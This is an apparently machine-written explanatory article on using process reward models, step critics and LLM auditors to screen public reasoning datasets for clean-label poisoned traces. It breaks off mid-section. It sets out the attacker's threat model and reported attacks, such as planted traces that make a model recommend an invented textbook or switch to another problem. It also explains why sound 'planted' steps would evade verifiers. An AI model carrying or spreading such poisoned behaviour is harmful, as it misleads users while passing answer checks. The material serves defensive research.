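# Process reward models and step verifiers as screens for corrupted reasoning data

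## Reasoning datasets, poisoned steps and the tools that check steps

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Developers often make one by supervised fine-tuning, which means training an existing language model further to imitate worked examples. Each example holds a question, a reasoning trace (the written chain of steps) and a final answer. Many sets of such examples are public, and anybody can publish one. An attacker can influence models that other people train by changing some of the steps in a public set, without changing any question or answer. Checking the answers, the usual quality control for these datasets, does not catch this. Several kinds of software now check reasoning step by step, and a developer could run one over a dataset before training and remove or repair the samples it flags. Researchers don't yet know how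 well this would work, partly because few have tried it on poisoned data.

### Why developers train on other people's traces

Stronger models generate most of the traces in these datasets. DeepSeek-R1, and later OpenAI's gpt-oss models, produce reasoning that anyone can read and copy, and model builders train smaller models on it, as *Learning to Reason* (2025) describes. Humans could write the traces instead, but *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) calls human-written traces prohibitively expensive to collect.

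Machine-written traces cost less, but they still require paying for the stronger model's output and for trial runs to find which questions and which "teacher" model give the best results. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments before settling on the recipe for their third release, a set of 1.2 million examples, and they note that many researchers cannot afford this kind of exploration. Using the finished set takes much less work. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026), fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on 100,000 examples drawn at random from that release took about 20 hours on 16 Nvidia H100 processors.

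*Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026) lists monthly downloads for popular reasoning datasets on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and data. OpenThoughts-114k had 76,000 a month, Nvidia's OpenMathReasoning (5.7 million samples) had 12,000, and s1K, a hand-picked set of only 1,000 samples, had 2,000. The list gives the size of OpenThoughts-114k as 228,000, exactly twice the 114,000 questions that Guha and colleagues report. The size it gives for OpenR1-Math-220k is also about double the number in the name, so the list may count some rows twice. Not every download leads to a training run, and nobody knows how many models have been trained on these datasets.

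It is safer to reuse only the questions from a public dataset and generate new reasoning traces. For *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model family, the developers collected questions from OpenThoughts3 and other open datasets, filtered them heavily, and then generated the traces themselves. This removes any poison that is only in the original traces. But most people download a dataset to avoid the expense of generating traces.

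Developers of public reasoning datasets mostly check the answers. The traces in Bespoke-Stratos-17k come from DeepSeek-R1, and *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that the dataset's developers filtered them with strict answer checks for mathematics and unit tests for code. OpenThoughts-114K also went through answer matching and unit tests. Later releases were less strict, and OpenThoughts2-1M includes 200,000 unverified samples. Guha and colleagues tried numerous verification and answer-filtering methods and found that none significantly improved the trained model. If stricter screening does not improve the model either, security is the only reason for developers to adopt it.

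### What the attacker does

The threat model, meaning the set of assumptions about what an attacker can do, is simple in outline. In the version that Chaudhari and colleagues set out, the attacker starts from a sound dataset of *m* samples, each consisting of a question *q*, a trace *c* and an answer *a*. The attacker picks *p* of these samples, replaces each trace *c* with an altered trace *c\**, and leaves everything else alone. The published dataset is then

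{(q_i, c_i\*, a_i) for i = 1 … p} together with {(q_j, c_j, a_j) for j = p+1 … m}.

The attacker uploads this set to a public site, knowing that the people who download it will use it for supervised fine-tuning, and wants the trained model to misbehave on a target topic. The attacker has no access to the training, does not know the model's architecture, the training settings or any further training afterwards, and cannot interfere once the model is in use. To avoid notice, the attacker keeps *p* small, typically 1% of the set or less.

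A poisoned step is one that an attacker puts into a trace to change the trained model's behaviour. A poisoned sample is a clean-label poison if its question and final answer are unaltered and correct. The term comes from older work on image classifiers, where the attacker left the labels correct. Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated*, study the same arrangement under the name "clean prompt, dirty CoT, clean output" (CoT means chain of thought). Their threat model is slightly wider because the attacker may also upload a model that is already fine-tuned, and screening a dataset does not protect against that.

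An answer check compares a sample's final answer with a reference, or runs its final code against tests, and discards the sample if it fails. In a clean-label poison, the final answer matches the reference or the code passes the tests, so the check keeps the sample and its poisoned steps, no matter how strict it is.

Earlier attacks on reasoning models were easier to stop. ShadowCoT, for example, used samples with a trigger in the question, a corrupted trace and a matching wrong answer, and the wrong answer exposes the sample. If the answer is correct, a defender has to read the trace to find the corruption. Foerster and colleagues put typical traces at 4,096 to 20,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). These traces include false starts, abandoned approaches and plain mistakes that dataset builders routinely accept, so a poisoned detour can pass for one of them.

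The attacks work, but unevenly. Chaudhari and colleagues altered 10 of the 1,000 traces in s1K, and a 14-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the dataset recommended an invented textbook on 79% of test questions about learning organic chemistry, up from 0% before fine-tuning. That percentage is the attack success rate, the share of test queries on which the trained model shows the behaviour the attacker wanted. The poisoned model also gained more than 11 percentage points on each of three standard reasoning benchmarks. The gain is measured against the model before fine-tuning, so the 990 unaltered traces would probably have produced it anyway, but it gives a developer a good reason to keep the dataset. Foerster and colleagues had less success when they tried to make a model drift from one problem to another in mid-solution. With poison making up about 17% of the training set, the written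 trace ended on the wrong problem in 64% of test cases, but only 14% of final answers were wrong, because the model usually returned to the original problem when giving its answer.

### Three kinds of checker

A process reward model, or PRM, gives each step of a solution a number. Its makers usually start from a language model, replace the output layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single score, and train it on steps labelled good or bad. In use, software first cuts the solution into steps, often at blank lines, and the PRM then outputs a score at the last token of each step. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, write the rule as

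r_i = PRM(q, s_1, …, s_i),

where *q* is the question, *s_1* to *s_i* are the steps so far, and *r_i* is the score of step *i*, usually between 0 and 1. The score depends on everything up to step *i* and on nothing that comes later. An outcome reward model, by contrast, gives a single score to the whole answer. PRMs can be small: the one in *TrajSelector* (2025) has 0.6 billion parameters, which makes scoring a large dataset affordable.

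PRMs differ in what their scores mean, and the difference matters a good deal for screening datasets. In *VersaPRM* (2025), the score expresses whether a step is correct and follows logically from the steps before it. In other PRMs, it estimates the probability that continuing from that step will lead to the right answer. Which of the two a PRM learns depends on how its developers labelled the training steps. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) argues that only the first kind should be called a PRM and calls the second a value model.

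A critique-writing verifier, or critic, is a language model that goes through the steps in order, writes down what it finds, and then gives a verdict on each. Zhang and colleagues used a 72-billion-parameter general model this way to check every step of a solution. The usual test is whether a critic can name the first wrong step or correctly report that there is none. Writing critiques takes more computation than outputting one score per step, as a PRM does, but the developer gets a reason with each flag and can judge whether the complaint is sound. PRMs and critics together make up the step verifiers, the tools that judge steps one by one.

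An LLM auditor is a general language model prompted to look for faults in a trace, often in the trace as a whole. Foerster and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 flag logical inconsistencies across the question, the trace and the answer. Chaudhari and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each trace for consistency from 1 to 10, with instructions to look for unnecessary deviations as well as inconsistent reasoning. Much of the difference between an auditor and a critic is in the prompt, and the same model can serve as either. Asking whether a step is correct picks out different faults from asking whether a passage belongs in the trace, because a poisoned step can be correct and still be out of place.

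Each DeepSeek-R1 call took Foerster and colleagues about 45 seconds, and they judged the method feasible for hundreds of samples but impractical for datasets of industrial size. Processing the 114,000 traces of OpenThoughts-114K one call at a time would take about 59 days. Calls can run in parallel, so cost is a bigger obstacle than time.

Both groups tested LLM auditors on their poisoned traces, but neither tested a PRM or a critic that gives step-by-step verdicts. Evidence about PRMs comes from other settings, mainly deliberate attempts to inflate their scores and tests of how well they find ordinary mistakes in mathematics.

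### From step scores to one verdict

A screen has to decide about whole samples, so it must reduce a PRM's step scores to a single number. The standard rules are the last-step rule, which takes the score of the final step, *r_n*; the minimum rule, which takes the lowest score in the trace; and the product rule, which multiplies all the scores together. Some papers also use the plain average.

An example shows the difference. Ana buys 17 boxes of 6 pens. Ben buys 17 boxes of 6 pens and 40 loose pens. How many more pens does Ben have? The second step of the solution below is false, since 17 × 6 is 102. The scores are invented to illustrate what a PRM that judges each step's correctness might output.

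| Step | Text | Invented score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana and Ben bought the same number of boxed pens. | 0.97 |
| 2 | That number is 17 × 6 = 112. | 0.08 |
| 3 | Ben's total is 112 + 40 = 152. | 0.90 |
| 4 | The difference is 152 − 112 = 40. | 0.94 |
| 5 | Ben has 40 more pens. | 0.96 |

The error disappears in step 4 and the answer is right. The trace scores 0.96 under the last-step rule, 0.77 under the average, 0.08 under the minimum and about 0.06 under the product. If a developer discards traces that score below 0.5, only the minimum and product rules remove this one.

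Taking the minimum step score is the right screen only for PRMs whose scores mean "this step is correct". If the score instead estimates the chance of eventual success, a well-calibrated PRM gives step 2 a high score, say 0.95, because anyone who continues from it will almost certainly subtract the 112 again and arrive at 40. The minimum rule then doesn't flag the step. The score is accurate but of little use for finding clean-label poison, which is designed to have a correct final answer.

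PRM developers choose rules along the same lines, for a different purpose. Zhang and colleagues argue that the minimum and the product suit scores that express step correctness. For scores that predict whether the final answer will be correct, they recommend using the last step's score, because the estimates depend on one another and the last one already reflects the whole solution. Their experiments supported this, as did earlier ones in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), where the last-step rule did poorly for PRMs trained on human labels and much better for those trained on automatic labels. Tiwari and colleagues accordingly use the last step's score for Skywork's open PRM, which estimates the chance of success, and the minimum for Qwen's, which locates the first error.

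Zhang and colleagues compared the rules on best-of-N selection, in which a model produces several solutions to one question and the PRM picks the best. This tests only how well a rule ranks answers to the same question. A dataset screen applies one fixed cut-off to traces on different questions, which vary in difficulty and length, and a rule that ranks eight solutions well may still do this badly.

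The most obvious problem in combining step scores is length. At a hundred tokens a step, a 20,000-token trace has 200 steps. If every step is sound and scores 0.99, the product is 0.13, so a long, careful solution can score lower than a short, sloppy one. If a PRM wrongly gives a low score to one sound step in a hundred, independently of the others, screening by the minimum score will reject about 5% of sound five-step traces, 63% of those with 100 steps and 87% of those with 200. Real errors are probably not independent, so these figures overstate the effect, but they show why a PRM that seems accurate on short school problems may be hard to use on the long traces in modern datasets. The average can instead miss a single poisoned step, since one step at 0.05 among 99 at 0.95 lowers it only to 0.94.

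Taking the minimum step score can also come close to just checking the answer, because some PRMs often give their lowest score to the final step, which usually states the answer. Zhang and colleagues tested open PRMs on solutions from a 7-billion-parameter maths model, and four of the PRMs scored the final step lowest in more than 40% of solutions. These solutions contained ordinary errors and no poisoned steps.

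### Detection, false alarms and the threshold

Developers judge a screen by its detection rate, the share of poisoned samples it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of clean samples it flags. Most screens output a score, so the developer must choose a threshold below which a trace counts as suspect. A critic that gives only a verdict has no threshold, but a developer can create one by running it several times and counting the complaints. Raising the score threshold can catch more poisoned samples but also discard more clean ones, and it never lowers either rate.

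This example uses a set of 1,000 traces, 10 of them poisoned, which is the proportion in the textbook attack. The results in the table are again invented.

| Threshold | Poisoned traces flagged (of 10) | Clean traces flagged (of 990) | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | 20 | 30% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 99 | 60% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 9 | 396 | 90% | 40% |

The strictest setting still misses one of the ten poisoned traces and discards 40% of the good data. The mildest setting discards little good data but misses seven of the ten. At the setting in the middle row, the screen flags 105 traces, of which only six are poisoned, so a person who reads the flagged traces by hand will find about 17 sound ones for every poisoned one. The ratio is this high because poison is rare. With equal numbers of clean and poisoned traces, six of every seven flags would be correct. Chaudhari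 and colleagues tested their defences on 100 poisoned and 100 clean samples. A balanced test like this is a fair way to measure the detection and false-alarm rates, but estimates of how the screen would perform on a real dataset must also account for how rare poison is.

A screen's detection rate has to be read alongside its false positive rate. If a screen flagged traces at random, the two rates would be equal at any threshold, so a useful screen must do clearly better than that. Chaudhari and colleagues tried a simple filter based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, on the theory that tampered traces would read less naturally. A threshold that removed 15% of the poisoned traces removed 18% of the clean ones, slightly worse than random flagging.

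Developers can measure a screen's false positive rate without outside help by running it on traces from a source they trust. The detection rate is harder to measure because it requires samples of the poison, and developers have only published kinds and kinds they can make themselves. If an attacker uses a different kind, the screen's detection rate may be far higher than the one measured, or close to zero.

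## The case for screening with step verifiers

Language models often reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. A check of the final answer passes these solutions, and it also passes clean-label poisons, which corrupt the reasoning but leave the answer correct. People who favour step verifiers therefore argue that developers should check the reasoning with a tool built to find faulty steps. The tool learns from ordinary mistakes and needs no examples of the poison, so it may catch a new attack if the poisoned step is also a mistake.

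Ordinary mistakes behind right answers are common. In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang et al., 2024), experts with doctoral-level mathematics checked solutions that open models had written to problems from four public test sets. Among solutions with correct final answers, the share containing a wrong step was 3.5% for GSM8K (grade-school word problems), 18.8% for MATH (competition problems), and 32.2% and 51.8% for OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (both Olympiad-level). No single model was much worse than the others. The models date from 2024, and stronger ones presumably make fewer mistakes on the same problems, but the pattern suggests that errors return as the problems get harder.

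A judge that reads the reasoning also does better than one that reads only the answer, at least in some subjects. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compared the two when models graded their own work, and reading the reasoning worked consistently better in mathematics and code. It did much worse on instruction following, where a model can state the right intention in its reasoning and then fail to carry it out in the answer. Public reasoning datasets consist largely of mathematics and code, so this weakness matters less for screening them.

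### Labels from people

OpenAI produced the first large set of step labels. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) asked human labellers to mark each step of model-written solutions to MATH problems as positive, negative or neutral. Their dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, and developers of PRMs still train on it. Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on these labels and used it to choose among many sampled solutions to each test problem. It chose a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, well ahead of both an outcome reward model and a majority vote.

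The training itself is simple. Each step *i* has a label *y_i*, which is 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one, and the PRM gives it a score *r_i*, as before. Training adjusts the model to minimise the cross-entropy loss, summed over the *K* steps of a solution:

L = −Σ_{i=1}^{K} [ y_i log r_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − r_i) ]

The first term of the loss applies only to good steps, and the second only to bad steps. For example, the false step in the pens problem, 17 × 6 = 112, has a label of 0. It adds 0.08 to the loss (with natural logarithms) if the PRM scores it 0.08, and 3.5 if the PRM scores it 0.97. Confident mistakes add the most to the loss, so training pushes the scores towards the labels. The PRM therefore learns the definition of "good" used in the labels, including anything the labellers got wrong.

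In PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues labelled steps "neutral" if they were subtly misleading, or technically valid but poor suggestions. A careful attacker might write such steps. Zheng and colleagues counted neutral steps as good when they trained their own PRM on PRM800K, so it learned to accept them. A developer who wanted a security screen might do better to count them as bad, though this would cause more false alarms.

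Lightman and colleagues wanted to get the most out of each label, so they mainly showed labellers solutions that their current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. PRM800K therefore contains many persuasive errors, which is useful for a screen, but comparatively few solutions in which a bad step leads to a right answer.

### Labels from rollouts

Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) labels steps automatically. A language model called the completer takes the solution up to a given step and finishes it *N* times. Software then compares the final answer of each attempt, or rollout, with the known correct answer. The step's soft label is the share of rollouts that get the answer right. Its hard label is 1 if at least one rollout does, and 0 otherwise. *Math-Shepherd* used eight rollouts per step to label around 440,000 solutions without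 any human marking the steps, and trained on the hard labels.

Such a label records whether a model can still reach the right answer from a given point, and a model can often do that from a bad step. In the pens problem, a completer that keeps the false 112 still arrives at the right answer, 40, while one that recalculates Ben's boxes as 102 but keeps 112 for Ana arrives at 30. Under the hard rule, one success in eight rollouts marks the false step as good. If each rollout has a 10% chance of recovering from a bad step, the chance that at least one of eight recovers is 1 − 0.9^8, or 57%. If each has a 20% chance, it is 83%.

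Sound steps are also sometimes labeled bad. On a hard problem, a weak completer may finish correctly from a sound step only one time in twenty, and then the step gets a bad label two times in three.

Screening is harder to justify when the PRM is trained on rollouts. Such a PRM learns to give high scores to wrong steps from which a solution can recover, and in a clean-label poison the attacker writes the steps that recover. Zheng and colleagues raised the same objection to rollout labels for ordinary errors. They added that the labels depend heavily on which model wrote the solutions, so a PRM may score other models' steps inaccurately.

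ProcessBench tests how well a verifier locates the first wrong step, with a maximum score of 100. Zheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model on PRM800K, which has human labels on 75,000 solutions, and it scored 56.5. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 28.9, about half as high, for a model of the same family and size trained on 445,000 automatically labelled samples in the Math-Shepherd style.

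Defenders of automatic labelling can point to newer methods than rollouts. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) uses an information measure instead (roughly, how much a step helps to pick out the right answer), and its PRM locates errors better than one trained on rollout rewards. But the measure still favours steps that lead towards the right answer, so it may reward the same bad steps. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses neither step labels nor known answers. Its PRM learns from a language model's joint scoring of several solutions, and it beat the same base model used as a prompted judge on all four parts of ProcessBench. Still, the evidence favours real step labels. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a PRM trained on pseudo-labels got a very low score, and the strongest PRM overall was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM,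 which had by far the most step-level supervision.

### Verifiers that write before they judge

Researchers now often call critics generative verifiers. Writing an analysis before the verdict leaves them room to redo a calculation.

In *R-PRM*, She, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a process reward model from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model. They had a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, write four analyses of each step they took from PRM800K. The analyses covered what the earlier steps had established, where the current step got its data, whether it was consistent with the earlier steps and whether its calculations were correct. They kept the analyses whose verdict matched the human label and trained the small model to imitate them. A second round of training used pairs of analyses, one with the right verdict and one with the wrong one, to teach the model to prefer the first. To score a new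 step, R-PRM writes ten separate analyses and averages the probability of a "yes" verdict across them.

R-PRM scored 65.2 on ProcessBench after the first round and 70.4 after the second. The R-PRM paper reports the second score as a gain of 11.9 points over the strongest PRM trained on the same human labels, which it lists at 58.5. The 58.5 looks like a slip, since that baseline's scores on the four parts average 56.5, the figure Zheng and colleagues give, so the true gain is about 14 points. Either way, the same labels produced a much better verifier once the model wrote an analysis first.

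The verifier in *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) was trained on only 8,000 step labels but beat PRMs trained on about a hundred times as many by up to 8 points on ProcessBench. *ScalePRM* (2025) also trains a verifier to write a rationale before each verdict. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) introduces FARE, a family of evaluators trained on many kinds of judgement at once. Its 8-billion-parameter version beat a specialised step verifier by 1.6 points.

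Written analyses can also fail to check the step. Zhou and colleagues found that when Qwen3-8B, used as a verifier, accepted a wrong step, its analysis tended to repeat the false calculation without redoing it. When it rejected a sound step, it tended to treat a minor wording issue as an error in reasoning. They suspected that the model leaned towards a verdict before it wrote anything about the step, and looked for that tendency in its activations at the paragraph break just before each verdict.

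To find a direction for strictness, the researchers had the model judge each flawed solution sixteen times and kept the solutions on which it sometimes caught the wrong step and sometimes accepted it. They took the average difference between the model's activations in the two cases. At the best setting, adding this direction while the model wrote new critiques cut the number of flawed solutions it passed by a third. A direction for leniency, computed the same way, cut the number of sound solutions it rejected by more than half. Besides changing its verdict, the model found the arithmetic error and gave the corrected result.

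Pushing every critique towards strictness made the verifier reject more correct solutions. The full method, VerifySteer, therefore estimates whether a solution is likely to be correct, then steers only in the direction the estimate calls for. With it, Qwen3-8B reached 72.3 on ProcessBench, against 69.9 for the best prompt alone. A majority vote over four critiques scored equally well but took about four times the compute. A strictness control would help a developer screen a dataset because it gives a generative verifier something like a PRM's threshold.

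The best evidence for screening with step verifiers comes from Hard2Verify, a harder test made up of solutions to recent problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam university competition. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B scored 31.4 on it. FARE-20B, a fine-tuned version of that model, scored 41.5, or 51.1 with steering. Even with steering, FARE-20B located the first error in only 37% of the flawed solutions, while it accepted 81% of the sound ones.

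Zhou and colleagues conclude from such comparisons that a model's skill at verifying tracks its skill at solving problems, so verifiers trained on older models go out of date quickly. Newer general models such as Qwen3 already outperform some trained PRMs several times their size. If this continues, a developer can improve a screen by replacing the model inside it, while the poisoned data an attacker has already published stays the same.

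### Finding ordinary errors

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions from twelve Qwen and Llama models, 400 to GSM8K problems and 1,000 to problems from each of three other sets. Half had correct final answers. Three experts looked for the first wrong step in each solution, using a reference solution. If they disagreed, up to two more joined until three gave the same verdict. Zheng and colleagues discarded solutions on which no three experts agreed, about 30% of the total. The experts found the task hard, and the first three agreed on only 47.8% of flawed Omni-MATH solutions.

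A verifier has to name the first wrong step or report that there is none. Its score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, *a* on flawed solutions and *b* on sound ones:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A verifier that accepts everything has *b* = 100% and *a* = 0, so its F1 is 0.

For a developer screening a dataset, the false positive rate on sound solutions is one minus *b*. The detection rate is at least *a*, and probably higher, because a verifier that flags the wrong step of a flawed solution gets no credit on ProcessBench but would still flag the sample. In the figures She and colleagues list, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B found the exact first error in 72.0% of flawed GSM8K solutions and accepted 96.4% of sound ones. On Omni-MATH, the rates were 55.2% and 83.0%.

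When ProcessBench appeared in late 2024, trained PRMs did worse on it than suitably prompted general models. The best existing PRM scored 42.1, GPT-4o scored 61.9 and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9. PRMs have since closed part of the gap. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scores 73.5, a little above the steered Qwen3-8B and R-PRM, but o1-mini, which was not trained as a verifier, is still well ahead of all three.

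The most useful figure for a screen would be the verifier's performance on flawed solutions with correct final answers, which the overall score does not show separately. There were 521 of these among the 2,221 flawed solutions, and they are the natural counterparts of clean-label poisons. The other 1,700 had wrong answers, so a simple answer check would have removed them. A verifier that is good at catching the 1,700 and poor at catching the 521 could have a respectable F1 but add little to an answer check.

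The solutions are also short, between five and nine steps on average, and PRMs do much worse on the long output of reasoning models.

A dataset screen has the finished trace, so it can use later steps to judge earlier ones. ProcessBench scores for PRMs do not show this advantage, because a PRM's score for a step ignores the steps that come later. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, point out that an early mistake can look reasonable next to the text before it and show up only when later steps build on it. They define two checks on a step, whether the earlier text supports it and whether it can support the next step. They prove, fairly directly from the definitions, that no method restricted to the first check can always find the earliest point at which the problem shows. Their method uses both checks. Where the two disagree, it splits the passage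 into smaller pieces, checks again and compares the candidate steps to decide which one caused the problem.

### Finding planted errors

Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBench* by having GPT-4o rewrite completely correct solutions from PRM800K to contain particular kinds of errors. The benchmark has 6,216 samples with 83,456 step labels. An average sample has 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are wrong, and the first wrong one comes at about the eighth step. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the samples and judged more than 92% of the alterations to be correct examples of the intended errors, so up to 8% of the labels they checked may be unreliable.

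The benchmark has nine categories. In one, a step contradicts another step. In another, GPT-4o left out a condition that the argument needs. Deception resistance is the closest to what an attacker would do, because its statements look correct but contain a subtle alteration. The ninth category is small and has only correct solutions, several for each question, to test whether a verifier accepts them all. The score combines an F1 for sound steps with an F1 for wrong steps, using weights that Song and colleagues chose to separate the models' scores as much as possible. Random guessing scores 50.

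| Verifier | How it judges | ProcessBench | PRMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd 7B | Score, trained on rollout labels | 31.5 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Score, trained on human labels | 56.5 | 58.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Score, trained on rollout labels filtered by a language model | 73.5 | 65.5 |
| R-PRM 7B | Written analysis, then verdict | 70.4 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4o | General model with a prompt | 61.9 | 66.8 |
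| o1-mini | General model with a prompt | 87.9 | 68.8 |
| People | | | 83.8 |

At launch, o1-mini and an experimental Gemini 2.0 reasoning model tied for the best score, 68.8, though Song and colleagues tested o1-mini on only 394 samples. Among PRMs, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM came first with 68.2. R-PRM's 66.8 is high for its size, but it trained on PRM800K, and PRMBench uses solutions from that dataset. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) excludes all models trained on PRM800K from its own PRMBench results for this reason.

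The verifiers' most common mistake is accepting wrong steps. One PRM accepted 95.5% of sound steps and caught 21.2% of wrong ones. The Gemini model accepted 89.0% and caught 49.8%. These rates are per step, so a verifier has two chances to catch a sample with two planted errors and thirteen chances to wrongly flag a clean sample with thirteen steps.

Some models' scores also depend heavily on the cut-off. Song and colleagues report a score of 65.1 for Skywork's 7-billion-parameter PRM in their main results but 36.2 in their analysis of bias, where it accepts only 30.1% of sound steps. A different cut-off could explain the gap.

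PRMBench also suggests that a developer who screens a dataset with the top PRM on a best-of-N ranking could end up with one of the worst at finding errors. Developers usually compare PRMs by having them choose the best of several solutions to each problem. Song and colleagues ran this test on seven PRMs, with eight solutions per problem, and found practically no correlation between the results and the PRMBench scores. Math-Shepherd did worse than random guessing at finding planted errors, but it chose better solutions than Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM.

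Of these tests, PRMBench is the closest to a poisoned dataset. It alters some steps of sound solutions in ways meant to be hard to see, as an attacker would. Because the errors were inserted deliberately rather than made by a model while solving the problem, the steps around them are sound, and a verifier cannot rely on the solution being generally poor.

PRMBench's alterations still differ from an attacker's poison in several ways. The volunteers checked that each alteration was a real error and that it changed the text, but not that the altered solution still reached the right answer, as a clean-label poison must. GPT-4o's task was to produce recognisable examples of error types, whereas an attacker tries to change what a model learns. An attacker can also discard drafts that a verifier catches, which nobody did here, and nobody trained the verifiers on poison. Finally, every kind of alteration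 in PRMBench is a flaw of reasoning. Its closest test for a step that is true but does not belong is the redundancy category, where the best Qwen PRM scored 50.4, about the same as guessing.

### Filtering reasoning data for quality

Developers already use verifiers and language-model judges to clean reasoning data, but they do it to improve quality, and in several documented cases the data was used to train verifiers.

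Lightman and colleagues tried an early version of this screening. They trained small outcome reward models on the same solutions, labeled either by checking the final answer or by their large PRM, which could mark a solution as wrong even when its answer was right. The reward models trained on the PRM's labels chose noticeably better solutions. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference to solutions with right answers but wrong reasoning. Under the PRM's labels, these solutions stayed in the dataset but no longer counted as good examples.

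Qwen's developers went further and removed data. They started from Math-Shepherd-style rollout labels, had a language model judge the same steps, and kept only the samples where the two agreed. This filter can catch wrong steps that rollouts recover from, because a judge that reads the step can reject 17 × 6 = 112 even when every rollout ends at the correct answer, 40. The resulting dataset has 1.8 million samples according to She and colleagues and 860,000 according to Zhou and colleagues, perhaps because they counted at different stages. The PRM trained on it scores 73.5 on ProcessBench, against 28.9 for a model of the same size trained on Math-Shepherd-style data. The two models differed in other ways too, but the gap is large enough that the filter probably explains a good part of it.

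She et al. applied a similar filter to written analyses, removing those whose verdict contradicted the human label. This left about 289,000 for R-PRM's first round of training. The second round paired analyses that reached the right verdict with analyses that reached the wrong one, and raised R-PRM's score on ProcessBench by 5.2 points.

The evidence that filtering on reasoning improves a reasoning model, and not just a verifier, comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and learns from rewards. *PRIME* (2026) compared training that rewarded a correct final answer with training that also required sound reasoning, as judged by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. The added requirement raised average accuracy on benchmarks from 37.12% to 41.70% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 43.15% to 47.07% for a 14-billion-parameter one. On the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics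 competition, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 21.04% to 29.64%. The requirement withholds the reward from traces that reach the right answer by luck, and a step verifier would remove the same kind of trace from a dataset.

This is in tension with Guha and colleagues' finding that filtering OpenThoughts did not significantly improve the trained model, but the difference between the two settings may explain it. In reinforcement learning, a model rewarded for a lucky guess will guess more often, so the damage builds up during training. In a fixed dataset from a strong teacher model, the number of errors doesn't grow, and the sound traces around them may dilute their effect.

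## The case that a poisoned step need not be a wrong step

Step verifiers look for errors, but an attacker may not need any. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the text of its training samples, and the quantity it minimises is

L = −Σ_t log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}),

where *x_t* is the *t*-th token of a sample and *p* is the probability that the model gives it. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the text is true. A false sum and a true remark about a product both make the model more likely to write similar things. An attacker who wants the model to recommend the product can use the true remark, and a verifier that judged every step perfectly would let it through.

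Foerster and colleagues raise a version of this objection, arguing that existing defences define "inconsistency" narrowly and that subtler poisons can evade them. They are right about what the defences check, but it is less clear how much an attacker can achieve with sound steps alone.

### Three kinds of poisoned step

There are three kinds of poisoned step. A false step states something untrue or draws a conclusion that doesn't follow. A diversion switches to a different problem. A planted step is sound but carries content the attacker wants the model to repeat. The table shows each kind in the pens problem, where the right answer is that Ben has 40 more pens than Ana. The steps and the Tally app are invented.

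| Kind | Poisoned step | Score for step correctness | Score for chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| False step | "17 × 6 = 112", used for both Ana and Ben | Low | High, because the error cancels |
| Diversion | "This is the same as asking how many pens they have together" | Low here, unclear for the steps that follow | Depends on whether the solver returns to the question |
| Planted step | "17 × 6 = 102, the kind of sum the Tally app is handy for" | High | High |

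When poisoned reasoning diverts to a different problem, a correctness score should fall at the sentence that claims the two problems are the same. The steps after that sentence are harder to score because each can be correct and follow from the one before, yet have no bearing on the original question. A PRM could learn to give such steps low scores, but only if its training data labeled them as bad, and Zheng and colleagues counted PRM800K's neutral steps as good.

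A planted step should score high on both measures, and a more accurate verifier will pass it more reliably. To find it, a developer has to check whether the step belongs in the trace, and current PRMs seem poor at that, judging by results in PRMBench's redundancy category.

A planted recommendation may also contain a false claim, which a verifier could catch. The argument against screening is therefore strongest where the attacker's goal requires no falsehood.

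### Traces that switch to another problem

Foerster and colleagues designed their poison so that a model asked about one particular problem would write out reasoning about another. The problem itself triggers the behaviour, however the user words it, so the question contains no odd phrase for a developer to search for.

Their main experiment used four problems that each ask for the remainder when a product is divided by 1,000. The first product is *x* factorial, the numbers from 1 to *x* multiplied together. The others multiply the first *x* Fibonacci numbers, the first *x* Lucas numbers (which follow the Fibonacci rule from different starting values) and the first *x* Mersenne numbers (each one less than a power of two). A poisoned trace starts with a few sentences of real work on one problem, followed by a claim that it is equivalent to the next problem and then a full solution to that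 next problem.

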